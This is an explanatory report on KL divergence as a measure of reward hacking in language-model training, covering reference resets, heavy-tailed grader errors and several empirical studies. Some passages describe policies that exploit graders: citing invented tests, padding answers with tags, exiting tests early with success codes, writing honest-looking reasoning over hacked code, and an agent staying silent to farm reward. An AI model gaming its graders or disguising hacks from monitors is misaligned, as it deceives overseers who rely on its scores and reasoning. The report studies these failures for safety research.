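The combined reference gives the plain answer 50.6% of the time, the formatted answer 47.7% and the hacking answer 1.7%. Both original models gave the hacking answer only 1% of the time. Its share rises because a geometric mean favours answers that the models give at similar rates, and their rates for the other two answers differ. Combining references can therefore reduce the KL divergence that results from amplifying a flaw they share.

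## What happens to the number when the reference is reset during training?

The Skywork team dropped its KL penalty after it had pulled the policy back toward an old reference model. A developer can instead keep the penalty and replace the reference with a copy of the current policy, which is called a *reference reset*. The reset drops KL from the reference to zero without changing the policy, and KL then rises again as training continues. KL logged after a reset therefore measures only how far the policy has moved since the most recent one.

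### Why developers move the reference

As a penalised run nears the best trade-off between score and KL, the penalty pulls the policy back about as hard as the grader pushes it forward, and learning stalls. A reset removes that pull, and the first moves away from the new reference add very little penalty because KL grows with the square of a small change.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA used reference resets to keep a small reasoning model improving through very long training. In *Scaling Up RL*, they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a version of GRPO on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Other teams had argued for dropping the KL penalty, but Liu and colleagues kept a small one (β = 0.0001) because their starting model could already reason coherently and the penalty helped to preserve variety. However, they found that the KL term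 could come to dominate the training loss, which made the updates smaller and smaller.

The team trained in eight consecutive runs, with hard resets between several of them. A hard reset replaced the reference and restarted the optimiser, which keeps running averages of past updates. The team reset when validation scores fell or stopped improving, sometimes as KL spiked. When they extended the first run without a reset, its score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. After a hard reset with the same settings, validation scores kept rising.

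This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new reference from that of the restarted optimiser. Later runs also changed the training data, the reward or the length limit. The finished model scored 14.7% higher than the original on mathematics and 54.8% higher on logic puzzles, though part of the puzzle gain probably came from learning to put answers inside the requested tags.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes Elastic Reset, an older related method that Noukhovitch and others proposed in 2023. It resets the policy instead of the reference. At regular intervals, the policy's parameters revert to a running average of their earlier values, and the average restarts from the initial model. KL from the initial model remains a consistent measure because the reference stays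 fixed.

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) updates the reference during training in DPO and two similar methods. In the hard form of its DPO variant, TR-DPO, a copy of the policy replaces the reference at fixed intervals, every 512 steps in the main experiments with Pythia models. In the soft form, the reference's parameters move part of the way towards the policy's after every step. With the 60% shift used for the same models, the reference is on average less than two steps behind the policy, so KL from it stays small however far the policy moves from where it started.

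Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the reference for a reason specific to this family of methods. During DPO, the probabilities of preferred and rejected answers usually both fall, and probability shifts to answers outside the training data. As the policy learns to separate a pair, that pair's training signal fades, and they suspect this makes the shift hard to reverse. Resetting the reference restores the signal, because DPO's implicit score is a log-ratio to the reference and returns to zero at the reset.

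They also measured KL from the original supervised model so they could compare runs with and without a moving reference. GPT-4 rated answers from 2.8-billion-parameter models for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. At low KL, the methods did about equally well. At higher KL, the versions with a fixed reference deteriorated sooner, while those with a moving reference reached a higher peak. Lowering β alone did not produce the same improvement.

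### Eight nats that read as half a nat

Suppose the policy is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and training shifts its centre by m without changing its shape. The KL from the starting curve is m²/2, so a shift of four standard deviations gives a KL of 8 nats.

If the developer resets the reference after every shift of one standard deviation, each of the four KL readings is 0.5 nats, and they add up to 2 nats. The policy ends up in the same place, but the last reading is only 1/16 of its KL from the start, and the sum is only 1/4. In general, when a bell curve shifts in k equal steps in one direction, the readings add up to 1/k of the KL from the start.

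The square roots of the readings add up correctly here, since four times √0.5 equals √8. Gao and colleagues assumed this when they analysed repeated rounds of training, because KL in their runs had grown with roughly the square of the number of steps. The assumption suits a policy that keeps moving in one direction. The next table compares three paths of four steps, where each step is one standard deviation long. The second path needs a bell curve in several dimensions, so that the curve can move in directions at right angles to each other.

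| Path | KL per interval | Sum of readings | Square of the summed roots | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps in one direction | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Each step at right angles to the others | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Forward, back, forward, back | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

The interval readings are the same in every row, so no formula can recover the KL from the start from them alone. For other distributions, the squared sum of the square roots isn't always an upper limit. In the earlier example where pass rates rise from 10% to 50% to 90%, it is 1.75 nats, slightly less than the true 1.76.

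When the reference is reset very often, KL from it measures how fast the policy is changing. Gao and colleagues point out that PPO discourages each update from moving the policy far from a recent version of itself, even in runs with no KL penalty towards the initial model. This slows the growth of KL from the initial model but doesn't limit how large it can get.

### What repeated rounds could gain

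Gao and colleagues were interested in rounds that also renew the grader. In this arrangement, developers collect fresh human judgements on the current policy's answers and train a new reward model before optimising further. Suppose each of k rounds covers a distance of d/k, where distance means the square root of KL, and the constants a and b in the fitted curve stay the same from round to round. Each round then adds (d/k) · [a − b·ln(d/k)] to the gold score, and the total is

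gold score = d · (a − b·ln d + b·ln k)

Splitting the same distance d into k rounds therefore adds b·d·ln k to the gold score. For the bell curve at 8 nats, using four rounds adds about 3.9b.

The formula also implies that k rounds can reach a peak k times as high as a single round, at k² times the KL. Gao and colleagues expect this to hold only up to some maximum k. They did not test whether the coefficients stay constant or whether the square roots add. Resetting the reference without a new grader gives less reason to expect this gain, because the grader still has whatever errors the policy has started to exploit.

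### Resets lower the price of KL

The optimum after several resets has a simple form. Ackermann and colleagues derive it by applying the formula for the best penalised policy repeatedly. Suppose every round uses the same grader and the same β, and training fully converges before each reset. The first round multiplies each answer's reference probability Q(y) by exp(s(y)/β), apart from rescaling. The result becomes the new reference, and the second round multiplies it by the same factor again. After i rounds,

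W(y) = Q(y) · exp( i · s(y)/β ) / Z

This is exactly the optimum of a single round from the initial reference with a penalty weight of β/i.

If the grader scores under the initial reference follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a converged round with β at 1 shifts the curve up by one. Four such rounds shift it by four, as one round with β at 0.25 would. The final policy is then 8 nats from the initial reference, but the KL divergence measured within each interval is only 0.5. All 8 nats are visible movement, so they represent real pressure on the grader. The developer set a penalty of one point per nat, but the final policy is the same as if the penalty had been a quarter of a point. With enough resets, the policy ends up giving only the answers that the grader scores highest, including any that it scores highly by mistake.

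The same derivation applies when the grader changes between rounds. The exponent then contains the sum of the graders' scores divided by β, so i rounds have the same optimum as one round with weight β/i and the average of those scores. Averaging partly cancels errors that differ between graders but leaves the errors they share. This is another reason to expect renewing the grader to help more than resetting the reference.

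Real runs meet these conditions only roughly. Liu and colleagues reset when a run got into trouble, not when it had converged, and they changed the reward during training. The equivalence still shows why the β of a run with resets isn't comparable with the β of one without. When Ackermann and colleagues tuned β for a 1-billion-parameter model, they searched values from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets and from 0.03 to 0.08 without.

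### Better summaries at the same KL

Resets may have no advantage over a lighter penalty if the optima are the same. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human-written summaries. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, the gold grader, labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries, and they trained a separate grader on those labels. They then optimised supervised models against the trained grader with a variant of GRPO, normally resetting the reference every 200 steps. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the gold grader scored the model's summary higher than the one in the dataset.

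| Model | Supervised only | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With resets, the smaller Pythia model rose from 62.2% to 78.1% and overtook the larger one trained without them. Only the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model didn't gain. Resets made little difference to DPO, contrary to what Gorbatovski and colleagues found.

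For Pythia 1B, the team plotted the gold score against KL from the initial model, so movement before a reset still counted. At the same KL, runs with resets had higher gold scores than runs with any fixed β the team tried, so the improvement did not come from how KL was measured.

They also compared a run with resets at β = 0.3 to an ordinary run at β = 0.06. The equivalence predicts the same optimum for both after five converged rounds. After 1,200 steps, the trained grader scored the two runs similarly, as expected, but the run with resets had a much higher gold score.

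The advantage did not carry over reliably to AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions on which GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. The win rates with resets and with an ordinary KL penalty were 17.4% and 16.9% at 0.5 billion parameters, 27.1% and 27.6% at 1.5 billion, and 49.2% and 52.8% at 3 billion. The team repeated the procedure twice more at 1.5 billion, training new supervised models and graders. Resets had the higher win rate in only one of the three comparisons at that size, 42.4% to 38.5%.

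### Flat optima and accurate graders

Ackermann and colleagues think resets help by leading training to *flat* optima, where small changes to the model's parameters barely change the grader score. They argue that the grader tends to be more accurate at these optima because similar answers from the policy rarely receive very different scores. If true quality changes only gradually between similar answers, a large difference in score between two of them must be a mistake by the grader.

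Suppose two wine-stain answers give the same advice and differ only in a heading. Their true quality differs by at most 0.2 points, but the grader scores them more than 2 points apart. Ackermann and colleagues prove a lower limit on the damage that such pairs do to the grader's *Bradley–Terry loss*, which measures how badly its scores predict preferences between pairs of answers:

excess loss ≥ 2 · [σ(K) − σ(D)]² · p

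Here K is the gap that the grader's scores exceed, D is the largest true difference between similar answers, and p is the probability that two answers from the policy form such a pair. The logistic function σ converts a difference in score into a probability of being preferred. With K at 2, D at 0.2 and p at 10%, the grader's loss must be at least 0.022 nats above that of a perfect grader. Producing fewer such pairs reduces this source of error, even if the grader stays the same.

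Measurements from a Pythia 1B run fit this account. After each reset, the score rose quickly and the gradient norm (the steepness of the slope that training follows) spiked. Once the score levelled off, the gradient norm fell, along with the grader's loss on the policy's current answers and the sharpness of the optimum, which the team estimated by randomly perturbing the parameters 32 times. Each new interval could then start from a policy whose answers the grader scored more accurately. This would explain why the team found it important to keep training after the score stopped rising. Longer intervals between resets generally worked better, but intervals of 400 steps required too much computation to be practical.

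The proof of the connection assumes that the policy chooses points in a continuous space, with bell-curve noise around an average choice. It also assumes that the grader's score varies smoothly and that true quality never changes faster than a fixed rate. Language models choose among discrete tokens, and it is hard to define a distance between answers under which true quality changes gradually, because changing one digit in a solution can make it wrong. The theorem also does not rule out a flat optimum where the grader is consistently mistaken, in which case low gradients would give false reassurance.

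Ackermann and colleagues provide more direct evidence from runs that penalised the gradient norm itself, with no KL penalty. On AlpacaFarm, this beat both the KL penalty and resets at all three model sizes in the main comparison, with a win rate of 59.2% for the largest. They also report gains with language-model judges and rule-based verifiers. These results support regularising the gradient more clearly than they show why resets work.

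Other explanations of resets fit the TL;DR results less well. The concern about falling probabilities in DPO doesn't apply to GRPO, which trains on the policy's own samples. If resets worked only by keeping the KL term from dominating, as Liu and colleagues' motivation suggests, a weaker penalty should work equally well, but no fixed β did. Ackermann and colleagues also tried keeping the initial model as the reference and lowering the penalty weight to β/i in interval i. This schedule has the same optimum in each interval as resets do, if the earlier intervals converged. It beat a fixed β but did not match resets. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gap to the recent reference, which keeps the policy close to the good region it has just found, while a weaker penalty towards the initial model does not.

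### Reporting KL after a reset

A developer who resets the reference needs to keep a copy of the initial model and measure the finished policy's KL from it directly. For whole answers this far from the initial model, the plain estimator is safer than K3, because K3's correction depends on answers that the policy now almost never gives. In the bell-curve example, K3 would usually give about 7 nats instead of 8.

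Readers also need to know when each reset happened, what β was in each interval and whether the grader changed, since these determine how far the resets weakened the penalty. If the reference moved continuously, readers need its rate of movement instead of the reset times. Interval readings can still show how fast the policy was changing, as long as each is labeled with its reference. For the bell-curve run, the complete entry would be 8 nats from the initial model, three equally spaced resets, and a β of 1 and the same grader throughout.

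## How can two runs with the same KL contain very different amounts of reward hacking?

KL from the initial model adds up every change in the policy's answers, and hacking may account for all of that total or almost none of it. A developer can therefore measure this KL, report every reset and still not know how often the policy hacks.

### Two policies at 0.60 nats

Suppose the reference model cites an invented laboratory test in 0.01% of its answers to the wine-stain question. The grader gives extra points for the test and scores all the other answers alike. One training run produces a policy that cites the test 10% of the time and keeps the other answers in their old proportions. Its KL is

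0.1 · ln (0.1/0.0001) + 0.9 · ln (0.9/0.9999) = 0.60 nats

A second run produces a policy that no longer gives some of the honest answers, which together had a 45% probability under the reference model. Every remaining answer becomes 1/0.55 times as likely, so the KL is −ln 0.55, which is also 0.60 nats.

| Policy | Hacking answers per 10,000 | KL | Visible part | Hidden part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
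| Reference model | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hacking policy | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Narrowed policy | 2 | 0.60 | under 0.001 | 0.60 |

The visible part distinguishes these two policies only because the grader rewards nothing except the hack. If the rare answer were a good tip that customers valued, a policy that gave it 10% of the time would have the same visible part and no hacking. KL also doesn't depend on how bad the hack is. An answer that told customers to mix bleach with vinegar would add the same 0.60 nats as the invented test.

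### A hack on one prompt in a hundred

Averaging over prompts can hide a hack that occurs on only a few of them. Suppose 1% of customers ask about silk, and the policy cites the invented test every time they do but answers every other prompt exactly as the reference model does. If the reference model again cites the test 0.01% of the time, KL is ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, on the silk questions, but only 0.09 nats averaged over all prompts.

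A policy that dropped about 9% of its honest answers on every prompt would have the same average KL. So would a policy that cited the test in 2.1% of its answers to every prompt, and it would hack twice as often overall as the policy that hacks only on silk.

If the developer estimates KL from 100 random prompts, there is a 37% chance that none mentions silk, in which case the estimate is exactly zero.

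### When almost no KL buys any score

In these examples the grader overrates the hack by a fixed amount. If it instead overrates some very rare answers enormously, KL hardly limits the average score. In the earlier example, a million sentences have scores from 0 to 100, except for one that the grader mistakenly scores at 100,000. Raising that sentence's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand adds about 100 points to the average score, at a KL of 0.006 nats. Reweighting the ordinary sentences could add at most 50 points.

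Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). The result depends on the *tail* of the grader's scores, meaning how quickly very high scores become rare under the reference model. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. Financial returns are an example. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, like a bell curve. If the scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

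The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t, and scale up all the answers that score above t by the same factor until their total probability is c/t. These answers score more than t on average, so for large t they add at least about c points to the average score. Writing F(t) for the reference model's chance of exceeding t, the KL is close to

(c/t) · ln [ (c/t) / F(t) ]

which is less than c · [−ln F(t)]/t. For a heavy-tailed distribution, −ln F(t) grows more slowly than t, so the KL goes to zero as the threshold rises, while the gain stays at c or more. The number c can be as large as one likes.

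The table shows this construction with c = 10 for three distributions of scores: a power law with F(t) = 1/t³, an exponential with F(t) = e^(−t), and a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average score rises by about 10 points or more in every case.

| Threshold | Share of answers above it | KL, power law | KL, exponential | KL, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
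| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 | 500,000 |

Only the power law is heavy-tailed. The exponential is the borderline case, and it counts as light-tailed because making the hack rarer and more extreme doesn't reduce the KL needed. With the bell curve, relying on rare extremes takes much more KL than shifting the whole curve, which would need only 50 nats to move up by 10.

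Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are light-tailed, a limit on KL also limits the average score, and the possible gain goes to zero as KL does. Reweighting the reference model's outputs by exp(score/β) raises the average with the least KL. With a heavy tail, those weights add up to infinity for every β, so the penalised objective has no best policy and there is no single rising curve for converting KL into score.

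The theorem carries over to language models because the construction can scale the probability of each whole answer by a factor that depends only on its score. All of the resulting KL is therefore visible, but there is so little of it that visible KL also fails as a measure of pressure on the grader here.

Kwa and colleagues write the grader score as true quality plus an error. If true quality is light-tailed but the error makes the score heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high score with an arbitrarily small KL. Its true quality still can't rise noticeably above the reference model's, because a small KL rules out a large gain in anything light-tailed. They call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*.

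The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, KL and score would more likely both keep growing, possibly along with true quality. They worry more about a fixed cap on KL. Once the average score is large, a policy at the cap gains most by making its rare hacks more extreme, and it can stay within the cap by lowering the quality of its other answers.

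The problem can't arise when a grader's scores are bounded, so the theorem doesn't apply to a verifier that only passes or fails an answer. But capping scores can cause harm. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true profits are heavy-tailed. Capped rewards would not penalize a ruinous loss more than a large one.

### Are real graders' errors heavy-tailed?

The negative result about heavy tails holds without any assumption about how the grader's errors relate to true quality. An earlier version of the argument assumed they were independent. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024), a forum post that preceded the paper, dropped this assumption as probably the weakest part of that version and extended the argument to training with a KL penalty.

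Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, the ideal policy's true quality grows without limit as β goes to zero. Very high scores then come partly from very good answers. This result does depend on error and true quality being independent.

Even when a grader's errors are light-tailed and average zero, selecting for higher scores can fail to keep raising true quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The grader scores unusually good and unusually bad answers perfectly, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 on answers within one standard deviation of average. Extremely high scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers that the grader has overrated. As the score threshold rises, the average true quality of the answers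 above it approaches a finite limit. The paper puts this limit at zero, the overall average, but a direct calculation gives one standard deviation above average, because the best of the mediocre answers need the smallest error to reach the threshold.

They also tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens looked roughly like a bell curve, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 short answers from Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores on random strings were harder to classify, with an outlier that might suggest a heavy tail. Overall, the results were consistent with light tails.

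The power-law example depends on answers that occur one time in a billion, and a sample of 16,000 is too small to reveal much about them. The team therefore also searched for high-scoring strings with a method designed to find adversarial inputs. The best string it found was so unnatural that Llama 2-chat gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time, and otherwise answered like Llama 2-chat, would have a KL of 13.35 nats, yet its average score would barely rise. If the scores of ordinary answers follow a bell curve, another policy with the same KL could raise the average by about five standard deviations.

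The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it can't rule out a heavy tail. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. Gao and colleagues' gold scores also fell as optimisation continued, which wouldn't happen if the errors were light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true quality. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the open ones too.

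### A one-time payment for silence

Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a heavy tail, but a modest KL may still be enough to exploit the grader completely. Cohen and colleagues prove this for behaviour that is simple to describe.

Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator of human demonstrators. It combines the predictions of every possible program, giving a program L bits long a starting weight of 2^(−L). We can extend any of these programs with an instruction to stop imitating and start maximising the score once a certain event has happened. If the instruction takes D bits, the extended program starts with 2^(−D) times the original's weight. Both programs make the same predictions until the event happens, so demonstrations from before the event can't change that ratio.

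The same is true of every program in the mixture. When the event first occurs, the imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least about 2^(−D) to maximising the score, even if no demonstrator would ever do so. A policy that switches at that moment has a KL of at most about D · ln 2 nats from the imitator. If the instruction took 30 bits (an arbitrary figure), that would be about 21 nats. This limit covers everything the policy does after the switch, however long it runs. Until the event happens, the policy can imitate perfectly, which adds no KL and leaves the whole KL budget for later.

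No real language model is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in an experiment. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a base model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the agent's reference model. A small sentiment classifier rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

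The team first tried an ordinary per-token KL penalty, but they couldn't find a weight that worked. Once the agent discovered a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when the penalty was strong enough to prevent this, the agent didn't learn anything. They instead built the policy so that its total KL over a conversation could not exceed a fixed budget of either 10 or 20 nats.

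The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the classifier gives an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Empty turns use so few tokens that many fit into one conversation, and the rewards add up. The first few empty turns used much of the agent's KL budget. After that, the base model assigned a high probability to more silence, so each further empty turn added very little KL. A budget of 20 nats also let the agent switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too small for this switch, and the agent kept up the silence less reliably.

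GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the first-named teacher, with margins of error between two and five percentage points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

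A KL divergence of 20 nats over 256 tokens averages about 0.08 nats per token. A policy could reach that total through slightly different wording throughout the conversation and still be a good teacher.

Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on 512-token conversations with the same total KL budgets, which halved the KL available per token. Empty turns were about as frequent as before with 10 nats, and more frequent with 20 nats because more of the conversation came after the switch. The researchers conclude that developers should consider total KL instead of KL per token.

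They also point out that a KL of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. They doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly stays silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent is further from the people the base model imitates than from the base model itself.

The evidence is thin. The team ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because its agent had learned to earn much less reward than the others. That run is still relevant, because it had the same KL budget as the other three. Cohen and colleagues don't claim to have confirmed the whole theory. In the theory, the agent's behaviour is simple because it maximises the score, but silence is simple for a different reason. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. The sentiment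 classifier was also a crude grader, and the experiment didn't include a policy that used its 20 nats harmlessly for comparison.

One proposed remedy is a more cautious reference, which would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrators gives it, and assign the remaining probability to asking a person for help. If the true model of the demonstrators is among the plausible ones, a policy's KL from this reference is never smaller than its KL from the demonstrators, so limiting the first also limits the second. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

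### What training runs report

Very few published runs let us compare hacking rates between finished policies with equal KL. Reports on hacking from 2025 and 2026 mostly give hacking rates without KL, or compare runs by the weight of the KL penalty, which doesn't determine how far a policy ends up from the reference model.

Ackermann and colleagues' runs with reference resets and Gao and colleagues' runs with a KL penalty both show that runs with equal KL can have different gaps between grader score and gold score. This is the closest evidence that such runs can differ in reward hacking, but neither team counted hacks.

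Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute counted reward hacks in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They trained four open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on competitive programming problems whose tests had three planted weaknesses. For example, a program could exit with a success code before the tests had checked anything. In the main experiment, the instructions described these hacks and told the model not to use them.

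The team used penalty weights of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all four models learned to hack with most of them. In a wider set of runs with the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, lower weights led to hacking more consistently, so the penalty had some effect. But the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model hacked at similar rates with a weight of 0.02 and with no penalty. The team tracked KL during training, but the write-up compares runs by penalty weight, so readers can't tell whether the two 7-billion-parameter policies were equally far from the reference model.

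The penalty also seems to have changed the model's written reasoning. With the weight at 0.02, the reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem, but the code then used a hack anyway. Golechha and colleagues first saw this in two pairs of runs, which they considered too few to show that the penalty caused it. The effect appeared consistently in follow-up runs with more random seeds and a second model, Qwen-2.5-32B. A plausible reason is that reasoning openly about a hack changes a long passage of text, while the hack itself may take only a line or two of code. A model under a KL penalty can therefore lower its KL by keeping its reasoning close to the reference model's and changing only the code. If so, the lower-KL policy would hack just as often and be harder to catch.

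*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied a setting small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters answered 64 multiplication problems, each with a two-digit number. On every problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one planted wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the planted answer made up about 13% of the model's accepted answers, averaged over the problems.

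The verifier gives a correct answer and a planted wrong one the same score, so the ideal penalised policy keeps them in the same proportions as in the reference model. As the penalty weight β falls, this policy's KL rises to a maximum, but the wrong share of accepted answers stays at 13% on average. Real training moved that share in both directions, depending on how the planted answers were arranged. It fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer and averaged 16% when all 64 problems had the same one, although the verifier made the same number of mistakes in both cases. True accuracy was 97% in the first case and 84% in the second.

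Li and colleagues trace the difference to the parameters that the problems share. Rewarding the answer "17" on one problem makes it more likely on the others as well. Training on problems whose verifier rejects "17" makes it less likely again, but this correction is missing if every verifier accepts it. When the team gave each problem its own copy of the network, the arrangement no longer mattered.

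The 16% is an average over ten random seeds that varied widely, from 2% to 56%, and the median seed ended below its starting level. With a learning rate three times as high, the share rose in all ten seeds, by about 60 percentage points on average. At that learning rate, the share still fell in every seed when each problem had its own wrong answer.

KL also rises when training removes hacks. Reducing the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 13% to 2.5% requires a KL of at least 0.07 nats. When Li and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.3 to the runs where each problem had its own wrong answer, that share returned to its starting level and accuracy fell from 98% to 82%. The penalty held the policy to the reference model's mix of accepted answers, which preserved the hacks that training would otherwise have removed. The model is tiny and the hacks were planted, so the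 percentages are a poor guide to large systems, but the result shows that a stronger KL penalty can lead to more hacking.

Where developers penalise KL can affect reward hacking more than how much KL they allow. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (2026) penalises KL only on the tokens of the prompt. A language model doesn't write those tokens, but it does predict them, so one can compare its predictions with the reference model's. The penalty leaves the answers free to change. On three tasks where ordinary training led to hacking rates of up to 100%, the prompt penalty kept the rate below 3%, and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

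Two further experiments support the paper's explanation that models learn to hack by changing how they represent the task. Adjusting the model's activations on the prompt gave better combinations of low hacking and high accuracy than adjusting them on the answer. Swapping prompt activations between models could also transfer or reduce hacking. A policy trained this way could move far from the reference model in its answers and still almost never hack.

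## What is KL still good for, and what should be reported beside it?

KL is a dependable scale for comparing runs of the same kind. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold scores followed a smooth curve for each method as KL grew. A developer who keeps the training method, penalty, grader, reference model and prompts the same can build such a curve from earlier runs. If true quality peaked near 40 nats in three earlier runs, a fourth run at 35 nats is probably close to its peak. If any of those conditions changes, the developer needs to build a new curve.

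KL also has a meaning that doesn't depend on any grader. As Cohen and colleagues point out, it is the evidence a reader can expect to get from the policy's answers that the policy, rather than the reference model, wrote them. At 0.01 nats per answer, a reader would need about 300 answers to gather 3 nats, or odds of 20 to 1. So when KL is that low, the policy can't have picked up a frequent behaviour that is new relative to the reference model, but it may have lost rare good answers.

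### What the reference model rules out

If the reference model gives an answer probability zero, any policy with finite KL from it must also give that answer probability zero. A small *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, does not guarantee this. Suppose the reference model never tells customers to mix bleach with vinegar. A policy within a total variation distance of 0.05 could still tell them to in 5% of its answers.

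Cohen and colleagues prove that the best policy within a limit on total variation makes only the actions with the highest expected score more likely. This holds even if the reference is the trusted person's own policy rather than an imitation of it. If the highest-scoring actions are harmful, all the probability that the limit lets the policy shift goes to them.

The KL guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because language models give almost every answer some probability. If the reference model gives the bleach advice one time in a billion, a KL of 1 nat still lets the policy give it in about 6% of answers. Cohen and colleagues' argument about cautious imitators suggests that supervised models will rule out very little.

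### How a penalty can help when its reading doesn't

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with and without a KL penalty. In some runs, a rule checked the final answer. In others, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model was given the correct answer and scored correctness from 1 to 5. The reward in both kinds of run also included points for format. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

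| Grader and policy size | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Rule, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

When trained with the judge and no regularisation, the larger policy ended up far worse than it started. Models filled their answers with extra brackets and new HTML tags, which the judge rewarded. With a KL penalty, the larger policy instead gained 18 percentage points. With the rule-based grader, the same penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by about eight points and made little difference to the larger one.

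The team used an untuned penalty weight of 0.05 for these runs, so a better weight might have done less harm. Only the 0.5-billion-parameter results are averages over three random seeds. Even so, the gap between 1.9% and 55.5% is large enough to be a good reason to keep a KL penalty when the grader is easy to fool.

A KL penalty can prevent hacking because many hacks are rare under the reference model. Suppose the reference model cites an invented laboratory test in 0.01% of its answers about the wine stain and recommends cold water and salt in 10%. The grader gives 2 points for the invented test, 1 point for cold water and salt, and 0 for anything else. Without a penalty, the best policy always cites the test. That policy earns 2 points at a KL of 9.2 nats from the reference model, while always recommending cold water and salt earns 1 point at 2.3 nats, so the hack uses twice as much KL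 per point. With β at 0.3, the best policy cites the test in only 2.1% of its answers and recommends cold water and salt in 74%.

That policy's KL is 1.28 nats. Another policy has the same KL if it cites the invented test in 19% of its answers and leaves the relative probabilities of all other answers unchanged. During training, the penalty discourages changes whose reward is too small to offset it, but the total KL doesn't show which changes happened. The protection also depends heavily on the penalty's weight, β. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy cites the invented test 96% of the time.

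The KL penalty also applies to useful changes. Raising accuracy from 3% to 52% requires at least 1.15 nats of KL. At a weight of 0.05, that subtracts about 0.06 points, while a correct answer earned up to 2. Because this minimum penalty is so small, the KL term probably held the small policy back by discouraging other changes that came with learning to solve the problems, such as new wording and layout.

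He, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *GARDO* that only answers the grader overrates need a penalty. They trained image generators, ranked each image within its batch under the training grader, and compared that rank with the image's average rank under two other graders. An image that beats 95% of the batch under the training grader but only 40% under the others is suspect. They report that penalising KL on roughly the most suspect 10% of images was enough to prevent reward hacking. If this carries over to text, most of the KL in an ordinary run needs no penalty.

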